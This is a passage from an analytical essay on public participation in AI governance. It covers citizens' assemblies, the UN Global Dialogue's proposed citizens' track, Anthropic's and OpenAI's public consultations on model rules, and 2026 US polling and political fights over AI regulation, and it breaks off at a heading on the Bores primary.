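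The committee repeated the recommendation in June 2026. Its vice chair, James Geoghegan, belongs to Fine Gael, one of the governing parties. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that AI will change every part of the economy and that earlier assemblies created momentum for action on difficult issues. He also cites research in which teenagers as young as 13 worried about their job prospects.

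The Irish government has so far planned other bodies instead of a citizens' assembly. The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026) reports plans for a committee of ministers chaired by the prime minister, Micheál Martin. A day later, Martin announced a forum on AI's effects at work and urged critics of the technology to focus on its positive side, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). Geoghegan was still calling for an assembly in November, according to The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses* (2026).

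### A global assembly on the pace of AI

National citizens' assemblies can't settle how fast companies should develop the most capable AI models, because the companies and governments racing to build them are watching their foreign rivals. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower improvement in AI models and promised outside evaluators lasting access to his company's systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and made the same promise. Later that month the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argued that this agreement would not stop the race. The American and Chinese governments each fear that slowing down would give the other an advantage, and American companies cite China as a reason not to regulate them.

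In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) compare the situation to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. Any of them can catch a hare alone, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag and goes after a hare only if he doubts that the others will stay.

Some invented numbers show how this works. They give the value of each outcome to country A:

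| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 2 |

If A is sure whether B will slow down or race, A does best by doing the same. If A instead thinks B will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing down is better only if p is above two-thirds. Good evidence that B is slowing down is therefore enough to make slowing down A's better choice, even without a world government to force B to do so.

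Landemore and Tang think such assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The evaluators could verify, but a rival has little reason to trust evaluators whom the companies bring in and who use limits the companies set themselves. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

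The argument depends heavily on the table's value of 3 for racing alone. If racing alone were worth 5 to A, A would do better by racing whatever B did. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, which no witness could solve. Landemore and Tang reject that description because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. But a government that thought the danger small and the lead decisive would set the value at 5. The assembly could therefore help only once both governments feared the technology enough.

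It is also unclear why an assembly would make a good witness. Its members couldn't inspect a model, so they would depend on the same evaluators. Organisers would need Beijing's permission to recruit freely in China, and a government that suspected a rival of cheating would probably trust its own spies first. The assembly seems better suited to deciding how much risk to accept for faster progress. Christiano would call that a choice of aims, and neither evaluators nor companies have a special right to make it.

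A month earlier, Landemore had set out a broader plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She accepts that an in-person process in many countries might take years that the world doesn't have. So she would begin with a consultation through the big companies' chatbots, which reach hundreds of millions of people, and within months produce a draft statement of what people want from AI and what it should never do. People would then test the draft in online discussions with each other. In the slowest stage, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. She wants the UN to convene that assembly, partly so that the companies that started the process don't keep control of it.

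The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring. She concedes that chatbot users are unrepresentative of humanity, and that models summarising their views may lose some of the world's moral diversity. She replies that the first democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected those constitutions rather than discarding them. That is a reason to improve a flawed beginning, but women were still right to deny that their original exclusion was legitimate.

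### Tang's case from Taiwan

Landemore's plan is mostly a proposal, while Tang has experience in government. In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry, which Tang then led, sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers. About 450 of the volunteers met online in small groups to discuss false information, including scam advertisements with AI-generated celebrities. They favoured making platforms verify who pays for advertisements and share liability for fraud. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with similar requirements.

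An automated moderator helped balance speaking time. The Loop's *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation* cites the Taiwanese forums as an early example of how AI could make large discussions cheaper without replacing human judgement. The ministry was already working on fraud, so the members may have made an existing plan easier to defend politically rather than changed it. But they addressed a specific problem and, unlike Belgium's panel, did so while legislators could still use the answer.

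Assemblies can also supply information that polls do not. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026), which introduces an interview with Tang, argues that polls give only broad indications of how people would judge competing proposals. A poll can show that most people want AI regulated, but it is less useful for finding out whether they would accept more expensive medicines or slower growth in return, since many will not have thought about that trade-off before being asked.

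### The campaign for a citizens' track at the UN

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Like the annual climate conferences, it brings governments together to discuss evidence from an international panel of scientists. Before the first meeting, Davies and Colom (2025), in *The UN’s Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat*, asked for the panel to cover AI's social effects and public attitudes, and for members of the public to have a permanent way to be heard at the meetings.

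Campaigners propose a citizens' track that would connect local and national discussions to official negotiations. The connections would be what Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, calls "docking points", where delegates consider what the public has concluded. About 30 organisations support the campaign. Four people from universities and civil society groups wrote a white paper on the idea, published the day the Dialogue opened, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026).

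More than 3,000 people attended the Dialogue, including delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists the official summary's recurring themes as capacity, human rights, children, international cooperation and gaps between rich and poor countries, but not a citizens' track. The campaign for such a track has since published recommendations for the next meeting, scheduled for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York (EconoTimes, *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue*, 2026). The campaign's website, Citizens' Track on AI, also lists workshops to design a toolkit that communities could use to hold their own assemblies.

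One of five options in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) would combine a core assembly, chosen by lot from many countries, with assemblies that communities organise themselves. The community assemblies can reach far more people, including groups that a lottery would miss. But people who organise a meeting about AI have selected themselves, much like those who answer an open call, so delegates would need to know which results came from a random sample.

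Davies argues that without participation, AI governance will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash. The claim about legitimacy follows from several democratic theories, but the claim about a backlash is a prediction. An assembly could prevent a backlash only if people outside it knew about it and cared what it said.

### Why should anyone else accept the result?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont gives the most serious reason to doubt citizens' assemblies in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Supporters say that an assembly's members resemble the public, and that they learn, argue and change their minds. Lafont points out that successful learning makes the members less like the public, because they end up with opinions that the public does not share. If a government then enacts their recommendations, everyone else must defer blindly to strangers whom they did not choose and can't remove.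 A voter can at least pick a party that roughly agrees with her, but she can't know which of 40 assembly members, if any, would have argued her side.

In the exit survey, members of the Swiss assembly reported on average a more favourable view of AI than they had held before, a statistically significant change. They may well have been right to change their minds. But someone who did not attend the talks and still dislikes AI can't regard the members' conclusions as her own just because the members resemble her in age and education.

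Landemore argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that a lottery treats citizens as equals because everyone has the same chance of a seat. That holds for a simple lottery in which everyone drawn agrees to serve, but EPFL's weighted draw gave volunteers unequal chances so that the group would look more like the population. Organisers who correct for refusals in this way improve descriptive representation but make the chances somewhat less equal. Neither descriptive representation nor equal chances makes the members answerable to anyone.

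A better answer is to limit what assemblies do. Lafont herself supports them when they inform public debate instead of replacing it, for example by showing that a law conflicts with what people think after studying it. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) suggests other narrow tasks, such as agreeing in advance on limits to what officials may do in an emergency, and reviewing afterwards whether they acted legitimately. Both would suit the safety agency in the hypothetical case, which may have to act too fast to consult anyone. But on Lafont's argument, a parliament should adopt the limits before they become binding.

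A referendum can also supply the missing authorisation. In 2018 Irish voters removed a constitutional ban on abortion by about two to one, after a citizens' assembly had recommended changing it. Swiss citizens could seek a similar vote on the EPFL proposals, because 100,000 signatures are enough to force a national vote on a constitutional amendment.

### Publicity, framing and follow-up

A referendum also draws public attention to an assembly. Without one, the two million or so people an assembly of 40 is supposed to reflect can easily miss it, and then it can't affect whether they think a rule is fair. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts over 1,000 such assemblies worldwide and says they build trust, but also calls them slow, costly and hard to scale. However, DemocracyNext promotes assemblies, and it is much easier to build trust among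 the few people who attend than among everyone else.

Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, hope that a global assembly would engage and educate millions. The political scientist James Fishkin has long argued that political equality, mass participation and careful deliberation are hard to achieve together. The first stage of Landemore's proposal would have mass participation but no random sample and little discussion, while the EPFL assembly had a random sample and more discussion but no mass participation. Her plan to use the two approaches in sequence is a sensible response to this difficulty, provided that the later stages happen.

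Organisers can also steer the result, even with good intentions. EPFL carries out AI research, and its AI Center helped to pay for the assembly. Marcel Salathé of the AI Center gave the opening lecture and spoke again the next day. One of the final proposals asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL as a possible recipient. None of this shows bias. The members chose the issues themselves, and they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But members can judge only whether the speakers they heard were fair, not whether other speakers would have told them something different. Organisers could reduce this doubt by letting critics of AI choose some of the speakers and letting members call their own witnesses. Similar doubts arise when AI companies consult the public, and Davies and Colom warn that industry money could co-opt citizens' input to the UN.

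Governments may also ignore the result. Landemore replies that Ireland's assemblies and France's climate assembly prove that the process works and lacks only a mandate. Giving assemblies more power would make them harder to ignore, but it would also strengthen Lafont's objection. Belgium's small German-speaking community has found a workable compromise. Since 2019 it has had a permanent council of former assembly members, which chooses the topics for new assemblies and tracks what happens to their recommendations. The elected parliament, whose members voters can still remove, makes the final decision, but it has to debate the recommendations and give reasons for any it rejects.

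## AI companies that asked the public about their models' rules

Like public bodies, some AI companies have asked the public for advice on AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have each asked about a thousand people how their models should behave. Both companies keep written rules on matters such as when a model should refuse a request and how it should discuss politics. During training, a second AI model typically picks whichever of several possible answers best fits the rules, and the company adjusts the model being trained to make similar answers more likely.

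A change to these rules can affect every user of the model in every country. It can also affect people who never use it, such as voters who receive political messages that a chatbot wrote.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic calls its models' rules a constitution. Its employees wrote the version in use in 2023, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public participation in technology, asked members of the public to draft an alternative. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the process.

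A survey firm recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not balance the sample by race. The researchers also admitted only people who said they had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot participants without this background had submitted confused or off-topic statements. They expected the filter to cause little bias, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But 42 per cent had not, and having heard of a product is a much weaker requirement than having talked about it in the past month.

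Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could agree, disagree or pass, and normally had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were duplicates, hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or impossible to put into effect with this kind of training, leaving only 275. According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's October 2023 account, one of the rejected statements would have kept people with a criminal record from using AI. That statement was about who should have access to AI, and the exercise covered only how the model should behave.

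To choose among the 275, software sorted participants by their voting patterns and found two groups. Each statement then received a score:

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Suppose group A contains 65 per cent of the participants and group B the rest. If 99 per cent of group A and 70 per cent of group B agree with a statement, 89 per cent of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.69. If 86 per cent of each group agree with another statement, it scores 0.74. The second statement ranks higher even though fewer people support it, because neither group has much objection to it.

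The cutoff score was 0.723, so only the second of these statements would have passed. More than half of all the statements failed. The researchers based the cutoff on length rather than on a theory of consent. They thought training was more likely to work with a document about as long as Anthropic's own constitution, so they counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too.

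A smaller group could block a statement that nearly everyone else wanted, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) oversimplifies when it describes the result as a kind of majority rule. But the score protects only minorities whose members vote alike on many statements. Disabled people spread across both groups, for instance, would have had no such protection, although the other participants did support a principle in their favour.

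The score also kept the most divisive questions out of the constitution. The two groups disagreed about a statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights and about another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, so neither passed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left it to the model to weigh conflicting principles. Elections and parliaments exist largely to settle disagreements, but this method returned them to the model and the company that trained it.

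Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response. The finished document had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). The two documents shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on balanced information and on access for people with disabilities, and more of its principles described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

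### How the public's model performed

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They did about equally well on a test of general knowledge and language (72.3 per cent correct for the public's model and 72.4 for the company's) and on school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test for stereotypes about disability, appearance and similar characteristics. It was also more likely to answer factual questions that some people find controversial. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the company's model refused to answer.

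Paid raters compared the models in conversation and found the company's model slightly more harmless. It scored 22 points higher on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. On the usual version of that scale, raters would prefer it about 53 times in 100. Huang and colleagues call the difference only just statistically significant, while Anthropic had earlier reported no significant difference.

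These tests suggest that a company can let the public write much of a model's constitution without making the model noticeably worse. They provide less evidence about whether the public got what it asked for, because nobody directly measured how well the model followed its constitution. The researchers also trained both models on the same prompts, which Anthropic later called a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts.

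Some of a model's behaviour also depends on technical choices that no participant saw. Early versions of both models responded to "hey" by apologising for having been harmful, because the training mix rewarded harmlessness much more than helpfulness. The team fixed this by reweighting the mix.

### What people wanted from ChatGPT

OpenAI publishes its models' rules in a document called the Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (August 2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of whom lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. The sample was more international than Anthropic's but far too small to represent the 19 countries.

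OpenAI showed each participant five to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, with four possible responses to each. One prompt, which Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment* reproduces, asked for a sexually explicit novella about a couple on honeymoon in Santorini. Participants ranked the four responses, gave their reasons, scored criteria for a good answer and wrote their own, but did not comment on the Model Spec itself.

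OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with this ranker about 80 per cent of the time. The figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI had picked contentious prompts, which probably lowered agreement. The ranker had also learned from data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than support for the Model Spec. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

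The researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked them against the participants' stated reasons. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, also considering safety policy and its product plans. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

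OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's account of which changes it adopted and rejected. One adopted change concerned political persuasion. The old rule allowed "general" persuasive content as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new wording clarifies that "general" content is content for a broad or unspecified audience, and that the rule is the same for every politician, party or campaign.

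OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that would have loosened its models' rules considerably. Many participants wanted the models to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but the company refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also wanted them to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said it had already intended to allow this but needed more research and better safeguards first.

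OpenAI's refusal on political content was reasonable, because a participant who approves of one tailored message has not necessarily considered a campaign that sends a different message to each of a million voters. But OpenAI designed the exercise and could have asked participants about such a campaign. Instead, it asked for quick judgements and then overruled them partly because they were narrow. A citizens' assembly would normally have heard from experts about the risk before voting.

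The company had also said that it would be less likely to adopt changes to rules that ranked higher in the Model Spec's order of authority. The highest rules include those against helping with catastrophic harm, so the public had the least influence over the rules that mattered most for safety. Many people would want it that way, as long as someone other than the company could check those rules.

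### The rules in 2026

On 21 January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that replaced the list of principles with a long explanation of how Claude should behave and why. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits five named people, several Claude models and many other contributors, and thanks reviewers from outside the company. Willison (2026) counted 15 of these reviewers by name, two of them Catholic clergy.

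Anthropic says that it sought feedback on the constitution from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but its announcement mentions no public consultation. Abiri's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) points out that the constitution does not refer to the 2023 experiment either. Anthropic did, however, use one of the public's clauses to train a model it released in the meantime.

Anthropic has continued to ask people about AI in general. Anthropic (2026) reports a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, of whom 64 per cent feared that AI would cause job losses. The company also collected the hopes and fears of nearly 81,000 Claude users, and Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says that it uses findings from its research to change Claude's behaviour. Participants may therefore have had some influence, but they did not vote on rules, and outsiders can't easily trace what changed as a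 result.

OpenAI acted on some of the results of the 2025 exercise, which its *Model Release Notes* credit with several improvements to the September 2025 version. The notes for the October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no public input, although those updates covered matters on which the public might well have views, including emotional reliance on chatbots and how models should treat teenagers.

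The companies' promises are modest. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that the company is "investing in" collective alignment and that public feedback has led to many changes since 2024. It gives no date for another round and does not commit the company to adopting the results. Any OpenAI employee may propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from several departments approves the final version. Anthropic promises to keep the current constitution on its website and says that it will probably consult more experts, in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology. It also hopes that a community of outside critics will form. On its website, Anthropic calls the constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude.

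### How much power changed hands

The Democracy Levels framework gives a way to compare these exercises by how much of a decision has passed from a company or government to a democratic process. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, modelled it on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, which describe how much of the driving has passed from the human to the machine.

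| Level | What the democratic process does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because the company decides alone | Anthropic's 2026 constitution |
| L1 | Informs the company, which chooses the question and interprets the answer | Anthropic in 2023, OpenAI in 2025 |
| L2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under criteria or a procedure fixed in advance | None |
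| L3 | Makes a decision that the company cannot veto, if it is feasible and within the agreed subject | None |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions that begin automatically when a set condition arises, such as the release of a new model | Meta's Oversight Board, on individual posts |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes, within a system of checks and balances | None |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's 2023 exercise at L1, because the public's statements informed a model but the company had not committed to using them. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the results, and L3 if it had promised to adopt them. They do not rate OpenAI's exercise, but it fits their definition of L1. OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the rankings itself and gave its reasons for refusing proposals only afterwards, without having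 published any criteria. Based on Anthropic's published account, the 2026 constitution belongs at L0, since advice from selected experts is not a democratic process.

A process can reach a high level without being democratic in other respects. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 because its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but it was not designed to represent users. Meta's Community Forums on AI aim to be representative, but they are at L1 because they only advise the company. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess the quality of the process, the company's ability to hand over the decision, and whether the public knows about and accepts the process.

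Anthropic's participants could propose their own rules but could not question experts or discuss the trade-offs. OpenAI's participants gave reasons for their choices but saw only cases the company had selected. Both exercises drew on people with an existing advantage, either familiarity with AI or the ability to read English.

Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding a company to the results of a poor process can be risky. If OpenAI's exercise had been at L3, the company might have had to allow tailored political messages because of people's reactions to a handful of examples. L2 would have suited the exercise better. OpenAI could have announced beforehand that it would reject any change that made mass manipulation easier, and let an outside body judge whether a proposal did so. The outcome might have been the same, but the company would have had less freedom to find reasons for rejecting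 changes it disliked.

### Approval without power

Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext asks whether a process can provide real oversight of the company that commissioned it, or whether it is a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy. In *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, she objects that the companies set the agenda, leave out important questions and aren't bound by the results. She also objects that the exercises fall short of accepted standards, for example by excluding people who know little about AI.

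The choice of questions put to the public may matter most. Participants could say how a chatbot should talk about politics, but nobody asked them whether to build a more powerful model, how quickly, or which customers to serve. Even a binding vote on the 2026 constitution would have left gaps, because the constitution applies only to Anthropic's general-access models. Abiri notes that the company said models for the American military would not necessarily be trained on it. His wider complaint about private power applies here too, since publishing a document does not make a company answerable to the people affected.

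One of Chwalisz's two suspicions is that the public receives no power, and this was true of both exercises. The companies could have ignored every answer, and participants could not overrule or remove anyone. In Pitkin's terms, the samples offered some descriptive but no formal representation.

There is little evidence that the companies gain approval by consulting the public. Users were not asked in either evaluation whether they accepted the rules more readily because members of the public had helped write them, and most have probably never heard of either exercise. Consultation that gives people no power may also fail to win them over. In a 2026 survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, 48.7 per cent of respondents said one of the main barriers to having a say in community decisions was that their view would change nothing. The respondents were mostly young, urban internet users,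 and the question did not concern AI companies, but people who feel this way about their own community are unlikely to expect more from a company abroad.

The companies also published much that critics could use. Anthropic released its data and listed statements it had left out, and OpenAI released its dataset and explained its refusals. Abiri's criticism of the 2026 constitution depends on Anthropic's evidence that the public would have written different rules. A company that wanted only good publicity would have done better to reveal less. Still, a company acting in good faith can keep all the power, and its successors may be less open.

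### From company trials to public rules

Ovadya and colleagues accept that government action is crucial but argue against waiting for it. Companies know their systems better than regulators do and can change course faster, and some governments are themselves undemocratic. Democratic methods may therefore develop sooner in industry, and governments can adopt them once they work.

A regulator might, for example, require a company to put certain default behaviours to a randomly chosen panel before each major release. An independent body would recruit the panel and choose the questions. The company would have to adopt each of the panel's rules unless it could show that the rule met a published ground for refusal, and the regulator would then test the model. Abiri's own proposal for a "Public Constitutional AI" similarly has the public help draft the documents that govern training, under the authority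 of public institutions. Arrangements like these would answer the objections about the agenda and the veto, which improving a voluntary exercise cannot do.

Such a regulator could use some lessons from the trials. Organisers should use prompts that match the public's rules, explain trade-offs before asking for judgements, and return the final wording to participants. But some of the methods may not last. The 2023 exercise turned short statements into one-line instructions, which suited the constitution of the time. The 2026 constitution relies on long explanations because Anthropic thinks models need to understand the reasons for their rules, and a list of popular statements can't easily supply those reasons. OpenAI's approach, in which people judge examples, depends less on the format of the rules.

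A regulator would also depend on the companies' expertise. The 2023 team doubted that it could have trained its models without working closely with the people who invented the method. Binding rules would achieve little unless someone could check whether a model follows them. Huang and colleagues had no direct test for this. In March 2026 OpenAI released tests that use a small number of examples to cover as much of the Model Spec as possible. An outside body could build on these, although a company that writes both the rules and the tests has an interest in the results.

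The companies' motives could also work against this plan. Ovadya and colleagues tell companies that democratic processes would cost them much less than complying with regulation after the fact or being broken up under competition law. That is a good argument for a trial, but it also gives companies a reason to offer voluntary consultations in the hope of avoiding binding ones. A legislature could guard against this by setting a date when consultations become compulsory.

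## AI in the United States elections of 2026

In repeated polls during the weeks before the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, most Americans said they wanted slower AI development and more regulation. Since 2025, however, President Donald Trump and many Republicans in Congress had been trying to stop the states from regulating AI, although no federal law had replaced the state laws. The elections gave voters a chance to object, but children, foreign residents and people abroad who use American models could not vote.

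### What people told the pollsters

NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults for the Associated Press between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 per cent too slowly. Those who thought it too quick included 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, according to the Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

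Support for regulation stayed high even when the question mentioned a drawback. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent opposed it. On the pace of development, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent chose an option to slow down. The poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have made people more anxious than usual.

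Two further polls came from groups with a political interest. Navigator Research, a Democratic-leaning polling project, found in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 66 per cent wanted more regulation, up from 60 per cent the previous December, and 12 per cent wanted less. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted more, as did 57 per cent of people who said they love the technology. The other poll, of 1,502 registered voters, was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had helped to defeat. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that half of these voters thought AI was moving too fast, and that voters in both parties said the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. The second result is weak evidence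 because few people would choose billionaires over the public.

People outside the United States also worry about AI. In EPFL's Swiss survey, most respondents were very or extremely concerned about losing control of AI. In Quinnipiac's US poll, 38 per cent were very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The Swiss may not be more worried than Americans, because losing control of AI is a milder fear than extinction.

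### Whom people trust to make the rules

Navigator asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48 per cent, followed by a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration with 33 per cent. AI companies and an international organisation got 21 per cent each, and 17 per cent trusted nobody on the list.

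Elected politicians also polled poorly on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 31 per cent approved of Trump's handling of AI and 67 per cent disapproved. The Democrats gained little from this, since 23 per cent trusted them more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. The two-point gap between the parties is smaller than the poll's margin of error of 2.9 points.

Navigator asked who should regulate, not whether the regulators should answer to anyone, so these answers do not show that respondents would favour the self-appointed safety agency in the hypothetical case. Many might be content with independent experts who work for an agency that Congress created and can overrule. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) proposes a similar division of work, in which the public sets values and priorities and experts carry them out.

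Distrust of both parties makes it harder to give such an agency a mandate. A voter who thinks neither party can handle AI has no obvious way to vote for better rules. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

### What polls can show about a minor issue

AI was a minor issue for most voters, but its importance was growing fast. In December 2025, 7 per cent of Navigator's respondents put it among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. By October 2026 the share had risen to 21 per cent, level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation and the cost of living (61 per cent). In the poll for Bores's organisation, AI ranked last of 13 issues.

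People's answers on a minor issue can still show which way opinion leans, especially when differently worded questions produce the same result, as they did here. But the answers are much less useful for choosing a policy, because someone who wants "more regulation" may be thinking of deepfakes, lost jobs or a ban on training dangerous models.

Polls like these also can't show whether anyone will choose a candidate based on AI policy. Suppose 66 of every 100 voters want more regulation and 12 want less. If two of the 66 and three of the 12 would switch candidates over AI, a candidate gains a net one vote by siding with the 12. A politician who ignores a large majority may therefore be judging the electorate correctly, even if donations play no part in the decision.

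### The attempt to stop the states

Because Congress had passed no general law on AI, states wrote their own. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, and New York followed with the RAISE Act, which concerns the safety of the most powerful models. AI companies object that they could have to follow 50 different sets of rules. Congress can preempt state laws, or override them with a federal one.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That margin overstates senators' support for state laws, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's leading advocate, voted to remove it after a compromise fell through. According to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025), Republican lawmakers were promoting similar language again by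 November. That language did not become law.

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order under which the attorney general had to create a task force whose only job is to contest the states' AI laws. The order also withheld part of a federal broadband fund from any state whose rules for AI counted as "onerous". A president can give orders to federal officials but can't repeal a state's law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has made this objection at every stage.

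In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override AI laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the commission has no authority to override state law.

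Colorado had retreated by then. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued over its act. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. EPIC says the new law drops many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have caused the retreat, or Colorado's legislators may have had doubts of their own. The threats were less effective elsewhere. Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

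The polls described above didn't cover whether the federal government or the states should write the rules, so they don't show that people oppose preemption. A voter can want rules that are both strict and uniform across the country. But blocking state laws before a federal law replaces them means less regulation, which only 12 per cent of Navigator's respondents wanted. In Pitkin's terms, the policy was poor substantive representation. Its formal basis was also weak, because voters had elected Trump to run the executive branch and he was using it to pursue something that Congress had declined to enact.

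### Two networks of AI money

AI executives and investors tried to influence who won seats in the next Congress, mostly through super PACs. These are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts to support or oppose candidates, as long as they don't donate to candidates or coordinate with them.

Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025 with around $100 million, supports light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. It has one arm for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans.

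Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) describes the network as a nonprofit, Public First Action, with ties to three super PACs. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million early in 2026. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), the company stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave the network $1 million. Anthropic's condition may matter less than it seems, because a grant for other work can free other donors' money for campaigns.

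By late June, groups that favoured safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and those that favoured looser ones $22 million, according to Fortune (2026), so the contest was not simply the industry against the public. Public First's position was closer to what most people told pollsters they wanted. But Christiano's argument for an equal say applies to both networks, since a person who gives $1 million or $25 million has far more influence than someone who only votes.

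### The Bores primary

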